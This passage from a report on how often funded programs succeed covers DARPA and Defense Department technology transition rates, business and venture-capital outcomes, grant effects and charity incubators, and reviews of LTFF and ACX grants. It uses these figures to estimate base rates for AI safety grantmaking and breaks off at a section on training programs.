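GAO considered demand and the link to a lasting interest the most important factors. Both were generally visible when a program began, so a funder could look for them in an application. Collaboration and technical achievement appeared only once the work was under way, and collaboration with a future user is partly a sign that transition has already begun. Ten programs are too few to measure how much any factor raises the odds of transition, so the list is more useful for deciding what to ask an applicant than for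 adjusting a probability.

DARPA leaves transition largely to its program managers and gives it lower priority than creating radically new technology. GAO recommended that the agency regularly review its transition plans, train managers better and share more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department declined, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

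### Eighteen programs from 1991

In 2001, researchers at the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation near Washington, found 124 unclassified products that had passed from DARPA to the armed services over about 40 years, including around 50 from the 1990s. But they didn't know how many programs DARPA had run in that time, so they couldn't calculate a success rate from the list.

They therefore followed everything that DARPA started in fiscal year 1991, whatever the outcome. They chose that year because transition typically took five to twenty years and the paperwork still existed. They identified 18 new programs from budget records, directors' statements and calls for proposals, though a few may have begun in 1990, and interviewed program managers, contractors and military representatives. They counted a transition if a product had become part of a system in use or of a major system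 under development.

By that test, 12 of the 18 programs (67%) had transitioned. The researchers had expected about 25%, based on earlier DARPA figures. They also compared the result with Stevens and Burley's 1997 data on new commercial products, which suggested a rate of 18–25% for projects at a similar stage.

Of the other six programs, five had failed and one, on vacuum electronics for radio frequencies, was still in research. Five of the six were in basic or applied research, where technical risk is highest. In three of them, the researchers found no clear objective, no plan for transition and little interest from the armed services. Developing a fuel cell for unmanned underwater vehicles proved hard, and DARPA and its industrial partners gave up after about six years.

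Chance also played a part in some successes. DARPA ended its SPEAKeasy program two and a half years early, when no other sponsor was ready to continue it. By luck, the program's manager found somewhere else for the work to continue.

### How far to trust the 67%

The sample has only 18 programs, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 41% to 87%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the expected 25%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

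The mix of programs may partly explain this result. Five of the 18 were "insertion" programs, which DARPA set up to get a technology into military systems quickly. Four others were consortia, in which companies shared the costs and presumably avoided the most speculative ideas. Seven of these nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine (56%), though a difference of two programs could easily be luck. Still, Cheney and Van Atta describe the years from 1988 to about 1996 as unusual for DARPA, because Congress and the White House pushed it towards technologies with both civilian and military uses. Following every program from one year avoids selecting for successes, but that year may still have been atypical.

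The definition of success was also fairly generous. A place in a major system under development counted as a transition, although the armed services sometimes cancel such systems or drop parts of them. DARPA paid for the study, and much of the information came from managers describing their own programs. The researchers reconstructed the list of programs ten years later and may have missed some, and those that ended quickly probably left the fewest records. They also chose to leave out one program, on combating illegal drugs, because it had moved to the Justice Department within two years. Including it would change the success rate little, to 63% if it failed or 68% if it succeeded.

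Incomplete records can also make the success rate look too low. Before this detailed search, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies had compiled its list of transitions in the 1990s from documents and interviews. That list contained only half of the successes that the researchers later found among the 1991 programs. Relying on it would have given a success rate of about 33% for the same 18 programs. Program managers leave every few years, and companies that sell a finished product often forget to mention who funded the early research. A foundation that checks old projects with a quick search may therefore miss many successes, as well as failures that nobody wrote up.

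The researchers also rated how much each adopted product mattered to the military. They called eight of the 12 "significant", which meant only that transition had happened. The other four were "very significant", meaning that the product had found widespread or important use. None was "disruptive", a label they kept for products that had dramatically changed how a service operates, such as stealth or the internet. These ratings were subjective, and a disruptive product may take more than ten years to recognise. They still show how quickly the rate falls as the definition becomes stricter:

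| What counts as success | Programs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in a fielded system or a major development program | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| The same, without the insertion programs and consortia | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| The same, counting only adoptions on the institute's earlier list | about 6 of 18 | about 33% |
| Widespread or important use | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| A dramatic change in how a service operates | 0 of 18 | 0% |

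The invented foundation in the earlier example needed a 40% chance of adoption to justify its grant for an inspection tool. If it took its base rate from this study, it would approve the grant at 67% and reject it at 22%. The right rate depends on what the foundation meant by adoption when it valued success at $750,000. The 67% rate is the closer match if it meant a single trial by one AI company, but it should start from 22% if it meant that several companies would come to rely on the tool.

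### Do most DARPA projects fail?

Neither GAO's review nor the 1991 study supports the common claim that 80–90% of DARPA's projects fail. GAO found the records too inconsistent to give any rate. Only a third of the programs in the 1991 study had not transitioned, and the upper bound of the confidence interval for the failure rate is about 59%.

The claim may persist because it sounds plausible and flatters the agency. DARPA lists tolerance for failure among the reasons for its success, so a high failure rate suggests boldness rather than incompetence. The Congressional Research Service's examples include research on telepathy for espionage and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which one director called a "damn fool" project and cancelled. These examples, like the internet, are not representative of DARPA's programs.

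The figure is also close to what people expected before anyone counted the programs' outcomes. The Potomac researchers guessed that 25% of programs succeed and 75% fail, and the commercial data they used implies a failure rate of 75–82%.

An 80–90% failure rate could still be correct for some unit other than programs, such as individual projects. A DARPA program usually consists of several projects, some of which compete with each other. Five companies worked on early designs for stealth aircraft, and only Lockheed went on to build the prototype. If each company's work counts as a project, four out of five failed, or 80%, even though the program was one of the agency's greatest successes.

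The success rate of Corona, an early spy-satellite program that DARPA ran, depends on whether one counts individual flights or the whole program. Its first thirteen flights either failed or carried no payload, according to Autonomy Global's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* The fourteenth photographed the Soviet Union in August 1960. By then, 93% of the flights had returned nothing useful, but the program had reached its goal, and it went on to produce more than 860,000 images. An AI safety funder must similarly choose whether to count teams or problems. If it funds five teams to attack one problem and needs only one good answer, each team's chance of success may be low while the chance that the problem gets solved is high.

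People who run agencies of this type don't agree on what failure means either. The Learning Agency reports that many of them would not call a program a failure if its mistakes were new ones. Adam Russell, a former acting deputy director of ARPA-H, the US agency for risky health research, calls a program a failure only if nobody learned anything from it. That standard may be sensible for judging managers, but it doesn't help a foundation whose grant model bases value on adoption.

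### Programs for nearly finished technology

The Defense Department also runs programs that help fairly mature technology reach military users. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) reviewed 20 of them, which had committed about $7.9 billion over three years. Those that tracked their results reported transition rates between 56% and 86%, averaging over 70%.

Engineers measure a technology's maturity on a scale from 1, where only the basic principles are known, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. Many of the 20 programs accept only technologies at level 6 or above, meaning a prototype has already worked in realistic conditions. In the programs run by the Secretary of Defense's office, projects mostly last two years or less. In some cases the future user pays part of the cost, so a customer exists before the work begins.

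The average is barely higher than the 67% for DARPA's 1991 programs, which is strange because DARPA's programs should transition much less often if it takes much larger technical risks. This may be partly because the 1991 programs were less risky than DARPA's reputation suggests. The Potomac researchers suspected this because the products had less impact than others from the same decade. The length of the follow-up may also matter. The Potomac researchers looked for transitions ten years after the programs began, whereas most of the programs in GAO's review stop tracking a project when its funding ends or soon afterwards.

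Some of the 70% were also weak successes. Nearly a quarter of the transitions reported for 2010 to 2012 were handovers to laboratories, test centres or companies for further development. One Navy program counts a project as a success if it shows that a risky technology is feasible enough for another part of the Navy to continue the research. If nearly a quarter of the 70% were also handovers for further development, only a little over half of all projects would have gone to a weapons program or directly to troops.

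Products handed over to a weapons program may still never be used. The Navy is one of the few organisations that checked. Its Future Naval Capabilities program reported a transition rate of 86%, the highest in the review. Of the 155 products it delivered between 2006 and 2011, 21% had reached the fleet, 44% had failed to, and 35% were still waiting. Multiplying the 86% by these shares suggests that roughly 18% of projects had reached the fleet so far, and that about 48% would if every waiting product succeeded.

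GAO recommended that all such programs track whether their technologies eventually benefit users. The Defense Department decided not to require this, saying that following hundreds of projects would take too much time and labor.

A more recent figure is similar. In 2015, GAO found that half of the 44 completed projects it examined from a fund for innovative technology had transitioned. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* gives higher rates for three programs that build prototypes for use across the armed services. In fiscal year 2023, 42 of their 50 projects transitioned, or 84%. The following year, 11 of 14 did, or 79%, with no results yet for one of the three programs. In the largest program, the services typically pay at least half the cost of each project. A funder should use a rate of around 80% only for a project whose intended user has made a similar commitment.

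Future rates may not be comparable with these. Officials had generally counted a technology as transitioned only when it became part of a formal weapons program, but in 2022 the Defense Department widened the definition to include putting a new capability directly into service and passing technology to industry or another government agency. This will tend to raise the reported rate even if nothing else changes. The department set up a group in 2024 to track transitions, and that work was still under way in August 2025. One official estimated that the department's data requests capture only 70–80% of the technology projects the military services have in progress.

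## How often do new companies and new charities succeed?

About half of new businesses in the United States are still open after five years. Results vary much more among companies funded by venture capital, which professional investors provide to young firms in return for shares. Of those that have shut down, been sold or gone public, about 41% ended with a positive price and about 1.4% with a price above $1 billion. Charities have no sale price, so their success rates depend more on the judgment of the organisations that fund or train them. Of the early awards from one US government innovation fund, 22% went to projects that reached a million people. A charity incubator estimates that 40% of its charities match the best in their fields.

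### How long businesses last

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a business as born when it first reports an employee, then tracks how long it stays open. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives average survival rates for 1994 to 2022. The bureau has also published a year-by-year record of businesses that opened in March 2013. *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, from the loan-comparison company LendingTree, uses newer bureau data, up to March 2025.

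| Years after opening | Average, 1994–2022 | Opened in March 2013 | Latest, to March 2025 | Latest, information industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 79.6% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 68.9% | – | – |
| 5 | 49.2% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 33.9% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| 15 | 25.5% | – | – | – |

In the last two columns, each row covers a different group of businesses. Those that opened in the year before March 2020, when the pandemic was beginning, had a five-year survival rate of 51.4%, about the same as earlier groups. Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025) gives a rate of 51.6% for businesses that opened in March 2019. This base rate is unusually stable, and it comes from nearly a million new businesses a year.

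Closures are most common in the first year and become rarer with age. About 69.5% of businesses that reach their fifth year also reach their tenth, and 76.1% of those that reach their tenth reach their fifteenth. A foundation estimating whether an organisation will last another five years should therefore start from 69.5% if the organisation is five years old and 49.2% if it is new.

The bureau counts establishments, which are usually single workplaces, and one firm can own several (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*). If a supermarket chain closes a branch, the bureau records a closure even though the chain carries on. The figures also leave out anyone who works alone. About 82% of American small businesses have no employees, and a founder who gives up before hiring anyone is never counted. Many AI safety grants go to one or two people with an idea, so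 survival rates for businesses with employees may be too high for them.

Survival is also a weak measure of success. An owner may close a profitable shop to retire, or keep a failing one open for years on savings. Investors in young companies judge success more strictly, by how much money they get back.

### What happens to companies with venture capital

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) studied how much the founders of American venture-backed companies received when their companies were listed on the stock market, sold or closed. The average was $5.8 million, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than $1 billion.

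Many of the founders who received nothing had sold their companies. A draft by Hall and Woodward (2008) covers 20,961 companies that received venture funding from 1987 onwards, close to all of them in the United States. Of the 14,426 that had reached an exit, 51% had gone public or been acquired. Investors are usually contractually entitled to a set amount before the founders receive anything. If investors entitled to $20 million sell the company for $15 million, they take all of it. The sale looks like a success in a list of acquisitions, but the investors have lost money and the founders get nothing.

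Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, repeated the exercise with a larger set of companies, founded between 1987 and 2021:

| Outcome | Companies | Share of those with an exit | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | 2,046 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sale or merger | 17,536 | 36.6% | 18.3% |
| Shutdown | 28,376 | 59.2% | 29.6% |
| Still running | 48,010 | – | 50.0% |

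The first two rows add up to 41% of the companies with an exit, but only 20% of all companies, because half are still running. If all of those were eventually acquired or went public, the rate would reach 70%. The final figure will probably be much closer to 41%. Azevedo and colleagues think even 41% is too high, because commercial databases tend to miss failures. They partly corrected for this by counting a company as shut down if it had raised no money for five years, though this rule could misclassify a few healthy companies that no longer needed investors.

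Investors can sell a company for a positive price and still lose money. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study in which the European Investment Fund, an EU body that finances small firms, examined the companies in its own portfolio. The fund's investors lost everything in 709 companies, sold 829 at a loss and sold 527 at a profit. About two-thirds of the companies sold for a positive price, but only about a quarter sold at a profit.

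Very large successes are much rarer. Azevedo and colleagues found 667 exits worth more than $1 billion in 2025 dollars, which is 1.4% of the companies with an exit and 0.7% of all companies. Only 42 exits, fewer than one in a thousand, were worth more than $10 billion. Prices are missing for about 3,700 listings and sales, but a billion-dollar sale rarely goes unnoticed, so the count of billion-dollar exits is probably nearly complete. Among exits with a known positive price, the median was $44 million and the mean $258 million, and the top 1% accounted for 40% of the total value.

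The share of founders who receive nothing is almost three-quarters in Hall and Woodward's study and 84% in the newer one, probably mostly because the method changed. Azevedo and colleagues estimate a 74% chance that a company's founders all receive nothing, which nearly matches the earlier figure. They also include a 38% chance that an individual founder leaves before the exit and receives nothing, even if the others do well. The 38% comes from companies that joined a stock exchange, where some people described as founders were missing from the official lists of large shareholders. Some of those people had done very well. Most of Facebook's five founders left before its listing, and all of them became rich. The 84% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and founders' odds may not have changed much since 2010.

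A founder has only one company. Hall and Woodward calculated that a founder with ordinary caution about risk would value that gamble at only slightly more than zero, despite the average payout of $5.8 million. A foundation with, say, fifty grants can spread its risk as venture investors do, so it can reasonably back projects that their founders would be unwise to stake their own savings on.

All these companies had already raised money from professional investors, which most young firms never do. The 41% and 1.4% are therefore rates for a selected group, and a new AI safety team with no track record would usually be outside it.

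### What a grant adds

The venture capital records show how funded companies fared, but not what they would have achieved without the money. Howell estimated the effect of funding using grants that the US Department of Energy gives to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research program. A first award of up to $150,000 pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for a second award of up to $1 million.

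Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the department's confidential rankings of applicants, because officials may have picked the better firms, and comparing all winners with all losers could therefore be misleading. In each competition, program officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would receive money, and a separate office then decided that number. An average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards (Howell 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*). The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should be about equally good, so a large difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the grant.

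An earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimates the chance of later venture funding at 10% without a grant and 19% with one. More than two-thirds of the increase came within two years. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite the published version for the same increase of nine percentage points.

A funder that has already decided to make such a grant should use 19%, the rate for funded firms, as its prior that the firm will raise venture capital. A funder that is still deciding should look at the nine-point difference between the two rates, because about 10 of every 19 funded firms that raise venture capital would have raised it anyway.

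Suppose a foundation offers $150,000 grants of this kind. If it enters 19% in its grant model, the grants will appear to break even when it values each firm's success at about $790,000 ($150,000 / 0.19). If it enters nine percentage points instead, each success has to be worth about $1.67 million ($150,000 / 0.09), more than twice as much. The foundation with the inspection tool assumed that nobody else would pay, which a real funder should check.

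Other results varied more between outcomes and versions of the study. In the 2014 paper, the grant raised the share of firms with any revenue from 52% to 63%, but had no robust effect on survival. A funder that judged the program by how many firms stayed in business would have missed most of the grant's effects. The estimates for patents are less stable. The National Academies cite an increase of at least 30% in patents weighted by later citations, while the 2019 report, which Howell wrote for the department, gives about 250%. Both estimates are positive, but they are too far apart for a funder to use either in a model with much confidence.

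Once Howell had accounted for whether a firm won a grant, the rank officials gave it did not predict its success, even though they had scientists' written reviews of each proposal. In Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, r would be about zero. However, officials ranked only applicants that the department considered good enough to fund, so they may be able to recognise a hopeless proposal even if they can't tell a good one from a very good one.

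Howell concluded that the grants helped because the money paid for a prototype, rather than because investors treated an award as a seal of approval. If they had, the rankings behind the awards should have contained some information about quality, and they did not. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first award in May 2011 for engineering and tests. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive credited the test results. The effect was largest for the youngest firms and in periods when venture capital was scarce, which suggests that a grant adds most where a team has few other sources of funding.

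The larger second award had little or no effect on later venture funding, though the estimate was imprecise. Just over half of the first-round winners that had raised venture capital did not apply for the second award. A funder that looked only at second-round firms would therefore miss many of the strongest ones.

Howell's figures are for energy companies seeking investors, and the comparison is most reliable for firms close to the funding cutoff. Raising venture capital is also an early step. If 41% of the firms that raised it went on to a sale or a listing, as in the national record, the success rate would fall from 19% to about 8%.

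### Innovations that reached a million people

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) applied something like the venture capital model to global poverty. USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, set it up in 2010 to pilot, test and expand new products and services in poor countries. Duflo and Kremer (2023) report that nine of the 41 innovations DIV funded in its first two years, or 22%, reached more than a million people (95% confidence interval about 11% to 38%).

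Reaching a million people is a demanding form of uptake, but not a final effect. Researchers had good enough data to put a value on only five of the nine. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, lists them:

- stickers that encourage bus passengers to speak up about dangerous driving
- dispensers for treating drinking water
- affordable glasses
- digital monitoring of attendance
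- software for community health workers

By 2019, these five awards, 12% of the 41, had produced an estimated $281 million in social benefits, about 17 times the cost of all 41. That implies a total cost of about $16.5 million, or $400,000 per innovation, which is close to the size of many AI safety grants.

The benefits are probably less concentrated than this calculation implies. It counts no benefits from the four other innovations that reached a million people, or from the 32 that did not, so the five account for all of the benefit partly because nobody measured the rest. The total could be too low for the same reason. The estimated value of the five has also changed. USAID's *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* gave a return of 5 to 1 and 55 million people reached. USAID (2022) raised these figures to 17 to 1 and more than 99 million people, citing a later analysis by Kremer and three co-authors.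 Some of the increase may be real, since a water dispenser keeps producing benefits every year.

Kremer also had a stake in the result, because he was DIV's scientific director, as he disclosed in a talk published by the International Economic Association (2023). A favorable evaluator could do little to inflate the count of nine in 41, but the dollar values depend on many judgments. Even if those values were ten times too high, the portfolio would still have returned more than it cost.

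The 22%, like Howell's 19%, is a rate for funded projects. Without a comparison with similar projects that DIV turned down, it is hard to know how many of the nine would have reached a million people anyway. By 2022, DIV had received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards, or about one for every 47 applications, so a typical applicant's chance of both winning an award and reaching a million people must have been far below 22%.

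Kremer and Thomas found in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that the widely used innovations were more likely to have low costs per user, rely on existing distribution networks and build on rigorous evaluations. A funder can check for all three in an application, but because there were so few large successes, the pattern could easily be weaker in the next group of awards.

Integra's *LEAP III DIV India Lookback Report* (2024) found a much higher success rate for DIV's work in India, confirming nine innovations as successful and three as unsuccessful, a rate of 75%. The reviewers looked for substantial growth after the award and considered evidence of benefits to users, but they did not require a million users. They also listed only the cases they could confirm. The projects' maturity seems to have mattered too. Two of the four innovations with a first-stage award succeeded, compared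 with nine of the ten with a second-stage award (two innovations had both). These numbers are tiny, but one would expect this difference, because a project usually has more evidence behind it by the second stage.

DIV's former staff now run an independent successor, The DIV Fund, which reports more than 300 innovations and $260 million in awards over 15 years. Counting how many of those innovations reached a million people would give a much narrower range for the success rate than the first 41 alone can.

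### Charities from an incubator

Ambitious Impact, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, starts new charities. Its staff research promising ideas, match co-founders with each other, train them for about two months and help them launch with a seed grant. According to *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*, a report from the incubator in 2023, the grants ranged from $50,000 to $200,000. The report sorts the charities into three groups:

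- 40% match or exceed the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, such as those that GiveWell recommends
- 40% are in a "steady state", which means that they do some good but less than the first group, or that their cost-effectiveness is unclear
- 20% have shut down or might do so

Placing a charity in the first group is a claim about its final effects per dollar, which is a high standard and one that few other records in this area try to measure. But the shares are the incubator's own rounded estimates, and a charity can apparently join the first group without a recommendation from GiveWell or any other outside evaluator. An incubator that raises money on its record has a reason to judge borderline cases favorably. The European Research Council's panels are a better model, because they graded work they had not helped to select.

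The "steady state" group includes every new charity for its first year, along with older ones that do moderate good and others whose effect is unknown. Counting the whole group as successes gives a success rate of 80%, and counting it as failures gives 40%, but neither is quite right. It would be better to follow charities of the same age, and to record separately how many have been evaluated and how many have passed.

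The 20% is also hard to compare with business survival rates, because it includes charities that were still open but might close. About 32% of American businesses close within two years and 51% within five, so the incubator's charities seem to last longer. Part of the difference may be that many of the charities are new, since a growing incubator always has many recent launches. In the comments on the same report, the incubator said it expected about one in five charities to shut down over time. It also thought that if founders tried more ambitious projects, especially in policy, more charities might close but the average charity might do more good.

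Ambitious Impact has grown since then. The EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* page refers to a record of 50 organisations in 2026, and the next round will be for animal charities only. If the shares from 2023 still held, about 20 of the 50 (40%) would match the best in their fields. Even if each charity were judged perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 26% to 55%. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's co-founder and CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie said its charities had reached more than a billion animals and 75 million people. Most of that reach could come from a few charities, so these totals can't be used to update the 40%.

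Unlike a funder of speculative research, the incubator also looks for problems where existing evidence suggests that a well-run charity could do a lot of good cheaply, and then recruits people to start one. An AI safety team often has to discover whether its idea works at all. The incubator's 40% may be a fair starting point for a new organisation that will carry out a tested method, but it is probably too high for one that still has to find a method.

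### Why company records are a poor guide to charities

A company that fails its customers usually runs out of money, so a company's survival is some evidence that people want what it sells. A charity gets its money from donors rather than the people it serves, so it can survive for decades without achieving its aim, as long as its donors believe in it. Samantha Kagel, the chief executive of Ambitious Impact, said in an interview with Coefficient Giving that business founders look for problems that people will pay to solve, while hers look for problems where a new charity could set the standard for cost-effectiveness. A charity's finances don't show whether it has met that standard.

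If the team with the inspection tool gives it away and lives on grants, it might stay open for ten years without a single AI company using the tool. It might also close after two years because a leading company has copied its method and now runs the inspections itself. The foundation would get what it paid for only in the second case, but only the first would count as a success in a survival rate.

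Investors' returns can also mislead a charitable funder. A start-up that abandons its first product and makes a large profit from another is a success for its investors, but a foundation that funds a team to find faults in AI models wants that particular work done. If a large AI company bought the team and moved it to advertising, the sale would count as a success in a venture capital database even though the safety project had ended.

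Companies and charities also fund their growth differently. A profitable company can use its revenue to reach more customers, whereas a charity often has to raise more donations for each additional person it helps. This may be why low unit costs and existing distribution networks were so common among DIV's largest successes. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an AI safety tool should be cheaper to expand. But it may have only a few important users, and adoption by one of them could matter more than a million downloads. A foundation can use DIV's method of counting users against a fixed threshold, but it needs a threshold that suits its own grants.

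## How have AI safety grants turned out so far?

AI safety funders rarely publish what became of their grants. The most detailed outside review covers only 23 grants, from 2018 and 2019. Between 48% and 74% of them met or beat expectations, depending on how one counts the grants the reviewer could find almost nothing about. Most of the later evidence comes from grantees and training programs describing their own results. None of that evidence gives a rate for how often an AI company or a government ends up using the work, which is what the invented foundation wants to know.

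### Twenty-three grants from 2018 and 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity's future. It belongs to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), one researcher looked up the recipients from the November 2018 and April 2019 funding rounds. Each had had at least two years to produce something.

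Sempere searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work. He then judged whether each project had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He worked largely alone, kept the searches brief and contacted few grantees. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
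|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Unknown (he found almost nothing) | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

The success rate depends mainly on the six grants in the fifth row:

| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Met or beat expectations, by number | By funding |
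|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Left out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| Counted as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

Some of the grants with unknown outcomes probably succeeded, though surely not all of them. Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unknown grants were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000, so counting them all as failures gives a lower success rate by funding than by number of grants.

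Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which he found intuitively disappointing. He did not explain the figure, and it is lower than his table implies. The closest rate is 41%, measured by funding. If only grants that beat expectations count as successes, the rate is 26%. Funders who quote this review should use the table instead of his range.

Even the table is weak evidence. With 11 successes in 23 grants, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 27% to 69%, without allowing for errors in judging which grants succeeded. Outsiders can't check most of Sempere's individual assessments, because he kept them private to spare grantees who had taken a reasonable risk and failed.

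### What "as expected" means

A grant may meet expectations and still achieve very little if expectations were low. One of Sempere's two published examples is a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. By the organiser's account, the money kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, because the case for its value was about the same as three years earlier.

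The other example is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead viewers to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. Of the four levels of success, the evidence is mostly about delivery for the Moscow grant and about uptake for the videos, and the final effect of both grants is unknown.

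The 48% therefore can't be used in a grant model as the probability of any particular outcome. It is closer to a check on the grantmakers' expectations, and by that measure the fund did fairly well, with six grants doing better than expected, five about as expected and six worse. The counts also leave out how much good each success did. One of the 23 grants could have done more good than the other 22 combined without changing the counts.

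The Long-Term Future Fund has changed a great deal since 2019. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, about 14 times as many as Sempere reviewed. It became more selective as money grew scarcer, and under its new standard it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025. EA Funds is now replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will have a full-time team and which it describes as "tolerant of failure". A success rate from 2018 may not apply to the new fund.

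Bergal and colleagues did not give a success rate for the 327 grants, but they added later reflections on a few of them. These suggest that even the people who chose the grants, and had access to the grantees, found it hard to tell whether the grants had worked. One manager had approved $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. More than a year later, he thought the team was performing at or above expectations, but he had become "more confused" about the grant's value. Another manager had never found Alexander Turner's research directions very promising, but he considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years because the work had turned out better than he expected.

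### Two rounds of ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has run a grants program for projects in science, politics, charity and technology. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025) reviews 73 grants from two rounds, which cost about $3 million in total. The first 40 date from late 2021 and the other 33 from early 2024. Manifund, the charity platform that handled the payments, puts the cost of those 33 at $1.35 million.

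After the first year, Alexander asked the grantees from the first round to rate their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". A count of the published ratings gives:

| Self-rating in 2022 | Projects |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 13 |
| 6 or 7 | 11 |
| 5 (as expected) | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 |
| No published rating | 7 |

By their applicants' own ratings, 28 of the 33 rated projects (85%) met or exceeded expectations. Counting the seven unrated projects as failures would reduce this to 70%. The average rating was 6.7, or 6.5 once Alexander included some projects he had kept private. He suggested that applicants might have underestimated their chances or inflated their progress, or that things might really have gone better than expected. The last explanation has some support, because the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor at the time, had given several of the projects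 much bigger grants.

The second explanation fits evidence from the US National Institutes of Health, where grantees rated their own work much higher than outside reviewers did. Later events also give some reason for caution about the high ratings. Three grantees had rated their projects 10 out of 10. By 2025, one had abandoned a plan to speed up the review of drug trials and moved into AI safety research. Another was still testing a deworming drug in patients, and the third thought the project had gone well but asked Alexander to keep the details private. The grantee who gave a rating of 1 out of 10 had returned the money because the research was harder than expected.

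Alexander did not calculate a success rate in 2025, and missing updates would have made that difficult. At least 17 of the 73 grantees had sent no new update. The share was higher in the older round (13 of 40) than in the newer one (4 of 33), so a funder who waits longer for results may hear from fewer people. A missing update did not always mean failure, since one of these grantees had become a respected voice on science funding in the US Congress. For two others, Alexander could find no trace of the project. Many grantees also said that his request had gone to their spam folders.

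Other projects achieved something they had not set out to do. A team in Seattle campaigned for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and the rival narrowly passed. Alexander left open whether his grant had succeeded. Anyone building a grant model would have to decide beforehand how to count such a result. The project failed if the funder wanted approval voting in particular, but it may have succeeded if the funder wanted any change to the voting system, although Alexander was not sure that the new system was better.

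Many projects finished a piece of work and then went no further. A group that had designed an open-source COVID vaccine never got it into wide use. A wiki on forecasting still exists but has little activity. Alexander had often suspected that an idea would stall at an interesting intermediate stage, and he concluded that he had been right in almost every case. This gives funders a reason to ask who will use the result, and to lower their estimate of the probability of uptake when the applicant has no good answer. But Alexander was relying on memory, and people tend to remember the doubts that proved correct.

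Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying and animal welfare groups. He was unsure about the science grants, because a published paper does not show whether anything changed. He was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, unproven start-ups. Sempere, who reviewed different grants, had noticed a similar pattern, with grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seeming to fare significantly better. These are only impressions, and Alexander warned that lobbyists may simply be better than scientists at sounding successful.

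Successes are easier to count among the program's start-ups. About a fifth of the grants, or roughly 15, went to projects that aimed to become companies. Alexander could find three of these, about 20%, that had reached a value of at least $1 million. The valuations were old, though, and Manifold, the most valuable of the three by his figures, had struggled to find revenue.

### The AI safety grants among them

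Seven of the 73 grants were at least partly for AI safety, and all seven have something to show:

- A graduate student who needed money to attend job interviews became a professor and now leads AI safety research at a university.
- A newcomer to the field now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.
- A workshop took place and published a report.
- A fellowship for journalists who cover AI completed its first class of seven.
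- Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was still running but urgently needed money.
- Two grants went to an Australian lobbying group, now called Good Ancestors, which gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate.

The apparent success rate is 100%, but most of these goals were modest. The workshop only had to take place, which counts as delivery. The professor's grant paid for a career step, and the student might have got the job without it. Good Ancestors has the best claim to uptake. Alexander credits it with helping to persuade the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and guesses that its work moved the government's attitude to AI risk from the 50th percentile of possible outcomes to the 60th. He would not count safety rules as an end result unless they prevented a catastrophe.

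### Programs that train researchers

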